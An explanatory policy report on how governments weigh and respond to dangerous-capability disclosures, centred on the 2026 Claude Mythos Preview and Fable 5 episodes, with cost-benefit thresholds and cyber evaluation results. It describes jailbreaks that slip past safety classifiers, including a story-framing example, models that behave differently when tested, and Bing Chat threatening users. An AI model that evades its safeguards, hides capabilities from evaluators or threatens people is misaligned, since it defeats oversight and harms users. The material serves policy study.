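# Government responses to disclosures of dangerous capabilities in AI, virology and cryptography

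## Capability disclosures and the ways governments answer them

Between April and June 2026 the US government responded twice, in very different ways, to news that an AI model could find and exploit weaknesses in software. On 7 April Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large American banks to an urgent meeting about Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model developed by the AI company Anthropic. They wanted the banks to attend to their defences, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models launched three days earlier, after hearing of one method of getting past Fable 5's protections. As a result, Anthropic had to disable both models for every customer, according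 to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Each episode began with a capability disclosure, which is a public or private report that a system, an experiment or a method can do something dangerous that people had not known to be possible or easy. Outside AI, a virologist makes such a disclosure by showing how a bird flu virus could spread through the air between mammals, and a cryptographer does so by breaking a widely used cipher on affordable hardware.

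In practice, much of the dispute is over the words "or easy". Often a specialist could already do the dangerous thing given months of work, and the disclosure shows that it has become easy. Fortune (2026) reported that in June officials said the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, while Anthropic replied that other available models could achieve the same result. If Anthropic was right, the finding exposed a flaw in one company's product but added very little to what an attacker could already do.

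### Who reports, and who hears first

Some disclosures come from a developer's own tests, so the company chooses whom to tell first. Anthropic's internal testing found that Mythos Preview could discover hidden software flaws faster and on a larger scale than any existing tool, according to Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*. The company talked to US officials before it announced the model, Bloomberg reported. It then gave access to selected firms, including Amazon Web Services, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. *Anthropic's Mythos* (Kutler and Weldon, 2026) describes this arrangement, which Anthropic named Project Glasswing.

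That sequence gives defenders a head start, but at first everyone else has to rely on the word of a company with a product to sell. Thomas Vartanian, who directs a centre on financial technology and cybersecurity, told Kutler and Weldon that risk managers would have to separate reality from hype, though he thought Mythos was much more than clever marketing.

An outsider may instead find a flaw in a model's protections, and can then go to the developer, the government or the public. The established custom in software security is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells those who can fix the flaw and publishes after an agreed time. The June finding, by Amazon researchers, quickly reached the top of government. According to a source in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Bessent was the first administration official to hear of it from Amazon's chief executive,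 Andy Jassy. On the day of the order, Anthropic wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the directive. The finder's choice of whom to tell can therefore determine whether officials and the developer are looking at the same document.

The first people to know about a dangerous method in a scientific paper are its authors and their colleagues, usually followed by the journal's editors and referees. A government may hear before publication if it funded the work or if an editor alerts it. After publication, everyone can read the method at the same time, including anyone who wants to misuse it. Nobody can then withdraw the method from people who have read it, whereas a company can switch off an AI model that runs on its own servers.

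Evidence of actual misuse is usually the most persuasive kind and the last to arrive, so a government that waits for it before acting accepts that somebody will be harmed first. The attacker knows before anyone else, and then the victim may notice, or the developer may if it keeps records and reviews them. Anthropic requires customer data for Fable 5 to be retained for 30 days so that it can study and stop jailbreaks, a policy it admits puts it at a disadvantage with customers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also commits the company to notifying the government of significant misuse patterns and sharing its threat reports with the government before publishing them.

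Some researchers want a fixed channel for reporting dangerous capabilities, because so much depends on who learns of them and when. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes a coordinator that would receive evidence from finders, through mandatory or voluntary reporting, and pass noteworthy cases to defenders for analysis and response, giving the US government and developers as much time as possible. A narrower version now has a basis in federal policy. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with industry to find and validate software flaws and coordinate their repair. The order does not assign the clearinghouse to receive reports about the capabilities of AI models.

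### Dual use, safeguards, jailbreaks and export controls

Something has a dual use when it serves both protective and harmful purposes. If a model finds an error in the login page of a bank's website, the bank's engineers can use that finding to repair the page, and a thief can use it to rob customers. In a May speech that Kutler and Weldon quote, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that firms can use Mythos to fix their own weaknesses and that malicious users can use it to find and exploit the weaknesses of others. Dual use gives heavy government responses a serious drawback, since an order that takes a tool away from attackers generally takes it away from defenders too.

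Safeguards are the training, filters, access limits and monitoring that keep a model from giving dangerous help. They can matter as much as the model itself. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic put strong safeguards on Fable 5, the version for general use, and offered the less restricted Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted partners. Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block harmful requests. If a user asks Fable 5 to build a chain of software exploits, the classifiers should block the answer.

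Anthropic deliberately set these classifiers to also block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and as a result honest programmers sometimes have their requests refused.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. For example, a user who has been refused an attack program might ask for a short story in which a character writes one. If the story contains working code, the jailbreak has succeeded. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic also describes minor jailbreaks, which get past the classifiers but reach only into the safety margin. It puts every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June in that group, though it is grading its own product. Distinguishing between jailbreaks is still useful, because Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any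 model fully resistant to them. If so, a government learns very little from the fact that a jailbreak exists until someone establishes what it unlocks.

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence before goods, software or technology, such as chip designs, go to foreign countries or persons. Under US rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign engineer in a California office can count as an export to that engineer's home country. The June directive similarly covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees.

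### The bodies involved

The US Commerce Department can both restrict technology and test it, through two offices. Its Bureau of Industry and Security administers the export rules for most civilian and dual-use goods, software and technology. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and evaluates AI models for dangers such as cyber attack and help with biological or chemical weapons. In September 2026 Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), and CAISI now appears on its website as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

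The UK government's AI Security Institute does comparable testing and helped probe Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds a large share of American biomedical research, so it can set conditions on how scientists do that work. The government created NIH's biosecurity panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, to advise on biological research that could be misused. The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US signals intelligence service. Under Executive Order 14409, its director decides which AI systems are covered frontier models, meaning models selected for review before release because of their cyber capabilities.

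### From watching to prohibiting

Governments can respond to a disclosure by monitoring, testing, issuing warnings, funding repairs, asking for delay, restricting access, pausing research or imposing a prohibition, listed roughly from least to most restrictive. A government can carry out the less restrictive responses with staff, money and phone calls, but for the more restrictive ones it needs legal authority over the people affected or control of their funding.

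Any agency can monitor a disclosed capability by reading what developers and scientists publish and following reports of attacks while it waits for better evidence. Testing also requires access to the thing being tested. An agency needs no permission to test a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that make it work. CAISI, for example, has assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. To test an unreleased model, an agency needs the developer's consent. In May 2026 NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release. Executive Gov reported that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations and that developers frequently gave it versions with reduced or no safeguards. Testing such a version shows what the model could do for someone who had defeated its safeguards, but measuring how hard they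 are to defeat requires a separate test of the finished product.

Finance ministries, central banks and cybersecurity agencies usually issue warnings, since they already know who is exposed. They need no special power to convene a meeting, although a bank is unlikely to ignore an invitation from its own supervisor. The banks largely decide for themselves what to do afterwards. Within government, a warning can become an instruction. The order in the Federal Register directs the Department of Homeland Security to issue binding directives, through its cybersecurity agency, to speed up the defence of civilian federal systems.

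Governments can pay for repairs, for instance by helping a small hospital replace vulnerable software. The legislature controls new money, but agencies can redirect some of their existing funds. Executive Order 14409 set aside no money, but gave the White House budget office 30 days to determine whether any existing grant programme had funds available for developers of AI tools that detect software flaws.

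A request to delay a release has no legal force, and almost any senior official can make one. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. OpenAI began with a limited preview, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this was not quite the process the company thought optimal. After such requests, it can be unclear who decided on the delay. Bloomberg reported that Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, listed Anthropic's agreement to hold back Mythos Preview among the steps that "we're taking", whereas Notice & Comment attributes the decision to Anthropic and its test results. Both may be partly right. A request also carries more weight when the officials making it can follow it with an order. The Decoder reported that on 12 June officials spent hours trying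 to persuade Anthropic to withdraw its model voluntarily, and sent the directive after it refused.

Restricting access limits who may use a technology without eliminating it. A developer can restrict its own product, as Anthropic did with Glasswing. When the US government restricts access to a private company's technology against the company's will, it usually uses export controls, which the Commerce Department administers. Executive Order 14409, as published in the Federal Register, preserves the powers that agencies already hold by law, although its section on frontier models states that it authorises no mandatory licensing of new models. Ten days later, the government turned to export controls.

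The power to pause research normally lies with whoever pays for it. NIH can suspend grants for a class of experiments, and a university that depends on those grants will stop. Suspending grants has little effect on companies that spend their own money, as the leading AI developers do. A general pause in AI development would probably need legislation. Giella reports that Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress in December 2026 to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Superintelligence here means AI that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field.

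Prohibition is mainly a tool for legislatures, because an agency can ban only what a statute lets it ban. A law can forbid a harmful use of a capability or forbid the capability altogether, which restricts legitimate users much more. Breaking into a computer without authorisation is already a federal crime, with or without AI, and Executive Order 14409 directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to do it. A bank can still use an AI model to try to break into its own systems, which a ban on the model would prevent.

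## Deciding how strong a response should be

An official choosing among these responses has to compare what each one would prevent with what it would cost. Usually nobody yet knows whether the danger is real, so the comparison needs a probability. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *H* the harm that a measure would avert if it is, and *C* the cost of the measure, which people pay either way. The measure is worth taking when

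*p* × *H* > *C*

Dividing both sides by *H* gives the threshold probability, *C*/*H*. A measure that would cause losses of 10 units and avert harm of 200 is worth taking once the danger is more than 5% likely. *C* has to include everyone's losses, such as those of a hospital whose engineers can no longer use a model to find flaws in their own systems. Warning the hospital by phone takes so little effort that weak evidence can justify it. Taking the model offline requires much stronger evidence or a much larger potential harm.

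### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Someone reports that an AI model can break into a common type of hospital software. Officials could take a narrow measure, such as having the developer block one kind of request, or a wide one, withdrawing the model altogether. The narrow measure costs 1 unit and averts 25 units of harm if the danger is real. The wide measure costs 6 and averts 50. The table gives each choice's expected benefit minus its cost.

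| Probability that the danger is real | Do nothing | Narrow measure | Wide measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | −0.5 | −5 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 1.5 | −1 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 2.75 | 1.5 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 6.5 | 9 |

The narrow measure is better than doing nothing when the probability is above 1/25, or 0.04. The wide measure is better than doing nothing above 6/50, or 0.12, but the narrow measure is still the better of the two at that point. Going from narrow to wide averts another 25 units and costs another 5, so it is worthwhile only above 5/25, or 0.2. Doing nothing is therefore best below 0.04, the narrow measure from 0.04 to 0.2, and the wide measure above 0.2.

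A graduated scale of responses can be right for this reason. It also means officials don't have to agree on an exact probability. If one official puts it at 0.06 and another at 0.18, they should still choose the same measure, even though their estimates differ by a factor of three.

An over-response imposes a burden greater than the harm it prevents, once officials weight that harm by its probability. At a probability of 0.1, for example, the wide measure produces a net loss of 1 unit. An under-response leaves harm that officials could have prevented with little burden. Doing nothing at a probability of 0.1 forgoes a net gain of 1.5 units, and stopping at the narrow measure at 0.3 forgoes 2.5. New evidence can change whether a response is too strong or too weak, because it changes the probability.

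Stronger evidence of danger does not justify a response that targets the wrong people or things. Suppose the wide measure averts only 30 units of harm, because most of the attackers who lose the model would switch to another one. It then averts 5 more units than the narrow measure but also causes 5 more. If the danger is certain, the two measures are equally good, and at any lower probability the narrow one is better.

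The political scientist Moshe Maor uses similar definitions. *Policy persistence, risk estimation and policy underreaction* (2014) counts a systematically slow response to increased risk as underreaction, along with an insufficient response or none. *Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment* (2019) defines overreaction as a policy whose social costs bring no offsetting benefits, whether those costs and benefits are objective or merely perceived. Overreaction is therefore partly a matter of interpretation. A developer and a security agency will put different numbers into the same formula, and writing them down at least shows where they disagree.

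### Testing first, and what to do in the meantime

Officials can also try to learn more before they choose. In the example, if the probability that the danger is real is 0.15, the best immediate choice is the narrow measure, worth 2.75 units on average. A perfect test would let officials take the wide measure when the danger is real, for a gain of 44 units, and do nothing when it is not. Testing first would therefore be worth 0.15 × 44 = 6.6 units on average, 3.85 more than acting at once.

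If each day of delay adds a loss of 4 units when the danger is real, the expected loss is 0.6 units a day, so testing is worthwhile if it takes less than about six days. This limit depends heavily on how unsure the officials are. If they put the probability of real danger at 0.9, the same test has an expected benefit of only 0.6 units, because they would take the wide measure even without it, and four hours of delay would cancel that benefit.

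Doctors face the same choice when they suspect a disease. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two threshold probabilities from the reliability and risks of a test and the benefits and risks of a treatment. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats without further testing above the upper one, and orders the test only between them. In the invented example, a perfect test that takes three days and costs 0.6 units to run is worth doing when the probability is between about 0.02 and 0.3.

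Real tests of AI models are far from perfect. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that models now distinguish between tests and real use more often than before, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release. A test that sometimes gives false reassurance is worth less than 3.85 units, and it is worth nothing if officials would do the same thing whatever the result.

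Governments can often take a reversible measure while they test whether the danger is real. Suppose, in the example, that the narrow measure halves the daily loss from 4 units to 2, that its cost of 1 unit can't be recovered even if the danger turns out not to be real, and that switching to the wide measure later costs another 5. At a probability of 0.15, testing with the narrow measure in place is better than testing with no protection if the test takes more than about three days. The narrow measure also extends the longest test worth running from about six days to ten.

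In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2018) describes a general version of this idea, a precautionary principle for irreversible harm under which a government pays a premium to freeze the status quo while it gathers information. The premium buys what environmental economists call option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) treats option value as one of two meanings of irreversibility.

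Few measures are completely reversible. A developer can switch a model back on, but customers do not recover the work they lost while it was off. *Precautions against What* (Sunstein 2005) points out that precautions also create hazards. They can, for example, leave defenders without a tool they need. A temporary measure needs an end date or a review, because the disruption it causes continues after the test results are in.

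### Measuring harm as capability gain

In the formula, harm means the harm a measure would avert, which can be much smaller than the harm a model or method could do. If attackers would cause 60 units of damage with a model and 50 with tools they already have, withdrawing the model averts at most 10 units. Officials therefore need to estimate the capability gain, which is what a finding lets an attacker do that available tools don't. Severity scales for AI findings are based on the same idea.

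Writers on AI policy usually call this comparison marginal risk. Bengio and colleagues define it as how much a model increases risk beyond what existing models or other technologies already pose, and report that some companies state the risk they will tolerate in these terms. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) recommends comparing AI models with technologies such as internet search engines. In June, Anthropic in effect claimed that the Fable 5 bypass gave attackers almost no additional capability.

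A government deciding how strongly to respond should compare what attackers can do with the disclosed capability to what they could realistically do without it. If a skilled team can already find a flaw in a month but a model lets an amateur find it in an afternoon, the gain to attackers is large because there are many more amateurs. The comparison changes when a second developer releases an equally capable model, because restricting the first then prevents much less harm. The benefit of a restriction may therefore be limited to what defenders can repair before the capability spreads.

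Comparing each model only with the one before it can understate the increase in potential harm. If ten releases in a row each add 5 units of potential harm, no single release looks alarming, but together they add 50. Also comparing each model with those available on a fixed earlier date would show the total increase.

### Why governments miss in both directions

Even a correct decision often looks wrong afterwards. In the example, the narrow measure is the best immediate choice at a probability of 0.15. Critics will call it too weak if the danger proves real, because it lets through 25 units of harm that the wide measure would have stopped, and alarmist if the danger proves unreal, because it caused 1 unit of harm and prevented none. An official who recklessly does nothing will still avoid a bad outcome 85% of the time.

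People find it hard to ignore a decision's outcome when they judge it. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. In one case, a physician chose a bypass operation for a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician had the same information in both versions. Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70.

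The sample was tiny, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, a preregistered replication published in 2023, found the effect again with 692 online participants. Baron and Hershey also explain that results from a run of similar decisions can correct mistaken probability estimates, and that someone who does not know what the decision-maker knew can reasonably treat a bad result as a hint of a bad decision. A legislature reviewing a decision based on a secret assessment is in that position, so publishing the assessment later would let it rely less on the result.

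Officials who expect blame will prepare for the failures that people can see. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found that US voters reward the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, even though $1 of preparedness prevents about $15 in future damage. But according to a later study by the 2035 Initiative, *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, legislators underestimate public interest in preparedness. If so, politicians may be neglecting prevention because they misjudge voters. Either way, a government may spend too little on repairing software before an attack and then restrict too much after one.

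Alarm can also grow through repetition. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) build on the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an event's likelihood by how easily an example comes to mind. An availability cascade begins when people express a belief about a risk and others repeat it, which makes the risk easier to bring to mind and the belief more plausible. Some people repeat the belief because they know little about the risk and assume that others know better, and some do so to win approval or avoid criticism, whatever they privately think.

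A capability disclosure could easily start such a cascade, because few people can check the technical claim. One bank's chief executive might conclude that a model is dangerous because a rival seems worried, and an official might then avoid saying that the evidence is weak for fear of appearing complacent. The same process can spread unfounded reassurance. Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for people who try to start cascades for selfish or altruistic ends. They grant that such campaigns often do good by overcoming public apathy. Their remedies include peer review, cost-benefit analysis and a public scientific database, which they say could lead to more regulation or to less.

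Political scientists studying disasters have asked why only some events get a government's attention. The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term focusing event in 1984 for a crisis that pushes a problem into view. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) uses a narrower definition by co-author Thomas Birkland. Under his definition, a potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals possible harm to a particular place or community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time.

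A dramatic public demonstration of an AI attack fits that definition well. A confidential report to an agency does not, because the public hasn't heard of it. Officials therefore feel less pressure to act, even when the danger is the same. An AI model that gets slightly better at writing attacks every month does not fit either. It is more like a disease outbreak. DeLeo and colleagues note that outbreaks, unlike earthquakes, usually reach the political agenda through indicators that accumulate over time.

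Attention does not guarantee a useful response. The Exxon Valdez oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, but school shootings seldom change policy despite the attention they capture. DeLeo and colleagues argue that even a new law does not prove that a government has learned anything, since many laws passed after disasters merely give more money to existing programmes. Maor and Tosun, in *The Politics of Non-Proportionate Policy Response*, describe a broader theory in which governments swing between underreacting and overreacting to information because they process it unevenly. In a post for LSE, Maor distinguishes disproportionate responses made by mistake from those that policymakers choose deliberately.

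Finally, governments rely on developers for much of their information, and developers have interests of their own. Bengio and colleagues observe that a company that delays a model for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft assistant that threatened some of its users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. Lawyers also commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court.

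Developers can mislead officials by telling them too much as well as too little. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) describes information capture, in which regulated companies gain control over decisions through the volume and technical complexity of what they submit. A company may also play down a danger to avoid restrictions, or exaggerate it to make a product seem powerful. Officials cannot correct for this by discounting everything a developer reports, so they need some ability to run tests themselves.

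### Acting before the evidence is complete

A public dispute over how much evidence a government should have before it acts arose in 2024, when California considered SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, saying that the approach had to rest on empirical evidence and science. Bommasani and colleagues, writing during the debate, argued that "highly committal policy" should require strong evidence, because major legislation passed without a clear understanding of the risks may do more harm than good. They wanted research on marginal risk, more transparency from developers and early warning systems.

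Casper and colleagues replied that demanding evidence can prevent people from gathering it. Developers choose what to disclose, and researchers study what is easy to measure, so a government that waits for evidence will systematically miss some dangers. A record without accidents can also be falsely reassuring, as the space shuttle Challenger's nine successful launches were before it exploded on the tenth. They also describe how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research to delay regulation. That history is a good reason to ask who benefits from waiting, but it does not show that any particular call for evidence is insincere.

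Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, for example by forbidding a release. Process regulation limits how they do it, for example by requiring them to register a model, assess its risks or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can justify postponing substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, since those rules produce the missing evidence and usually cost much less. They answer the objection that the paperwork would burden developers by saying that the leading companies have already committed to the most demanding of these practices.

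In terms of the formula, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. A highly committal policy has a large *C*, so it needs a higher probability or a larger harm to justify it, as Bommasani and colleagues say. A reporting rule has a small *C* and improves later decisions, much as a test does, so it can be justified at a low probability. A single standard of proof for every measure would be a mistake, because it would block measures with a small *C* that are worth taking or allow measures with a large *C* that are not.

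People still disagree about burdensome measures against very large harms. If a danger could kill millions, weighing the harm by its probability might justify a severe restriction even at odds of one in a thousand, but nobody can reliably tell one in a thousand from one in a million for something that has never happened. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted by Casper and colleagues, reject such estimates for advanced AI because there are no past data to calibrate them. Officials still have to decide without an estimate, and postponing a measure also has consequences.

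Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. The pace of AI makes the dilemma worse because the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years. By the time a legislature has good evidence about one model, developers may have replaced it.

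Governments can shorten the delay by choosing a response before the evidence arrives. Bommasani and colleagues propose a blueprint that would match conditions, such as a specific model capability or a demonstrated harm, to candidate policy responses. People who disagree about how likely a large cyber attack is could still agree on what to do if a model proved able to carry one out. Casper and colleagues find the proposal too vague to work with, and it does not specify who would decide that a condition had been met.

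## Warning banks and operators: Claude Mythos Preview

Bessent and Powell warned the heads of the largest American banks about Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, when nearly all the public evidence came from Anthropic. To decide how much money and staff time to spend in response, the banks needed to know how good that evidence was.

The public first learned of the model on 26 March 2026, when Fortune reported that Anthropic had accidentally left drafts of blog posts about it in a public database. Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model and said it presented significant cybersecurity risks. A few days later Axios reported that the company had also warned government officials.

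Anthropic made its formal announcement 12 days after the leak. It said in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally and first needed safeguards that could block such models' most dangerous outputs. It named eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. JPMorgan Chase was the only bank among them. The project also included more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model, donated $4 million to open-source security groups and promised a public report within 90 days.

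This arrangement depended on choosing trustworthy users. In the model's system card, a technical report released with the announcement, Anthropic explains that it monitored the partners' use but did not block suspicious requests, because defenders sometimes need to write attack code too. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that several unauthorised users had gained access on the day of the announcement.

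### What the disclosure rested on

An attacker needs a flaw in a program and an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the program should not allow. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that the model was much better than its predecessors at finding flaws and writing exploits. They put a program and its source code in an isolated container, asked the model in a short paragraph to find a flaw, and let it read and run the code. Copies of the model each worked on a different file, and a final copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

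Anthropic says it found thousands of serious flaws this way, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and had been there for 27 years. The thousand runs that uncovered it cost less than $20,000 in total. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a way to run their own code on someone else's machine, and had a working exploit the next morning. This should worry banks more than the number of flaws, because it means many more people could carry out an attack.

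Outsiders could check very little of this at the time. More than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, so describing them would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues instead published cryptographic fingerprints of some of their documents, which can later prove that Anthropic had the documents in April, but not that the contents are accurate. Anthropic's contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. But according to the security researcher Patrick Garrity, software maintainers have since rated only about 60% of the model's findings as high severity, compared with about 90% for the model itself.

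In an Anthropic test on the web browser Firefox, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, had produced two in several hundred attempts. The exploits used flaws that Opus 4.6 had found and that Mozilla, which develops Firefox, had already fixed in the next version. The test also left out the browser's sandbox, which stops a malicious web page from reaching the rest of the computer.

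According to the system card, the model received 50 groups of crashes and made five attempts starting from each, or 250 in all. It succeeded if it could run code that copied a secret file. Anthropic found that almost every success relied on the same two bugs, so it repeated the test without them. The system card presents the results as charts, and hugobowne, in *Section 3*, transcribes the figures:

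| Model | All bugs included | Two most exploitable bugs removed |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, full control | 72.4% | 4.4% |
| Mythos Preview, full or partial control | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| Opus 4.6, full or partial control | 15.2% | 7.6% |
| Sonnet 4.6, full or partial control | 4.4% | 12.0% |

The 181 successes therefore mainly show that the model could reliably pick out two easily exploited bugs and turn them into attacks, not that it found 181 different ways into Firefox. That skill is still valuable, since an attacker may need only one such bug. With those two bugs removed, the model rarely gained full control, even without a sandbox, but it still gained partial control far more often than the older models. Sonnet 4.6, another earlier model, scored higher without the two bugs than with them, but remained well behind Mythos Preview.

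### Tests outside Anthropic

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a range called The Last Ones, a 32-step takeover of a company's network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment, although it got stuck on the range's ordinary office systems rather than the industrial ones.

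These networks were easier to attack than a large bank's would be, because they had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. In May, AISI reported that a newer version did better, completing The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10, so within weeks another developer's model had matched the earlier version's result on that range.

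In April, Mozilla credited an early version of Mythos Preview with finding 271 vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 150. The security expert Bruce Schneier quotes the announcement in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). Earlier work with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) rates 180 of the 271 vulnerabilities as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

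Mozilla gives a flaw a high rating when it causes certain kinds of crash and normal browsing could trigger it, generally without building an exploit to confirm that an attack would work. In most cases an attacker would have to combine several flaws to take over a user's computer. The comparison with the earlier 22 fixes is imperfect because Mozilla had meanwhile built its own system for running AI models across its code, and more than 100 people contributed code to the effort. Still, these were real flaws that Mozilla considered worth fixing, which makes them better evidence than a count that only Anthropic could inspect.

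### How much of this was new

Soon after the announcement, Stanislav Fort questioned whether finding such flaws required Mythos Preview. Fort works at AISLE, a competitor that sells its own AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he tested eight small or cheap models on one of Anthropic's headline examples, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that lets an attacker take control of a machine by sending more data than a piece of memory can hold. He gave each model the function that contained the flaw, with some context about what the function did. All eight spotted the flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens (the small chunks of text that models process).

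Spotting a flaw in a single function is much easier than finding it in an entire operating system. Critics also asked whether the models could recognise safe code. Fort then ran six models three times each on the corrected function, and in 12 of the 18 runs they still reported a vulnerability. A bank using such a tool could waste a lot of time on false alarms. AISLE's *System Over Model* reported that in a later test, small models repeatedly found the same flaw without anyone selecting the code for them, which answers part of the first objection.

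The small models did less well at attacking. The FreeBSD exploit needed more than 1,000 bytes of instructions, but the flaw gave an attacker room for only about 304. Mythos Preview solved this by splitting its attack across 15 requests. None of the small models proposed this when Fort asked them about the problem, though some suggested other methods, which he did not test. He acknowledges that his experiments do not show open models finding and exploiting the flaw on their own.

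The research organisation Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion from wider evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI was less sure about the model's ability to find flaws. In May, serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations were 262% above their 2025 level, but spending on finding them had also risen sharply. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

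On this evidence, the capability gain was large for writing exploits and uncertain for finding flaws. This weakens the case for holding back one model more than the case for warning banks. If cheap models can already find many of the same flaws, banks have more reason to hurry. Better exploit writing also makes known flaws more dangerous, because an attacker can study a published fix to find the flaw and then attack anyone who has not installed the fix. Carlini and colleagues report that this used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks per flaw. In one case, Mythos Preview took under a day and less than $2,000 to build an attack that gives complete control of a Linux machine.

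### What authorities asked of banks

Bessent and Powell met the bank chiefs at the Treasury's headquarters. Bloomberg reported that the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs were called to the meeting, and that JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon could not attend. Regulators consider all these banks important to the stability of the whole financial system. The warning also covered similar models that might follow. Bloomberg did not mention any new requirement.

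The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell soon turned the warning into advice for companies. Its *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) recommended installing fixes faster, checking software suppliers, limiting who can reach each system and detecting attacks better. The firm noted that none of these measures was new.

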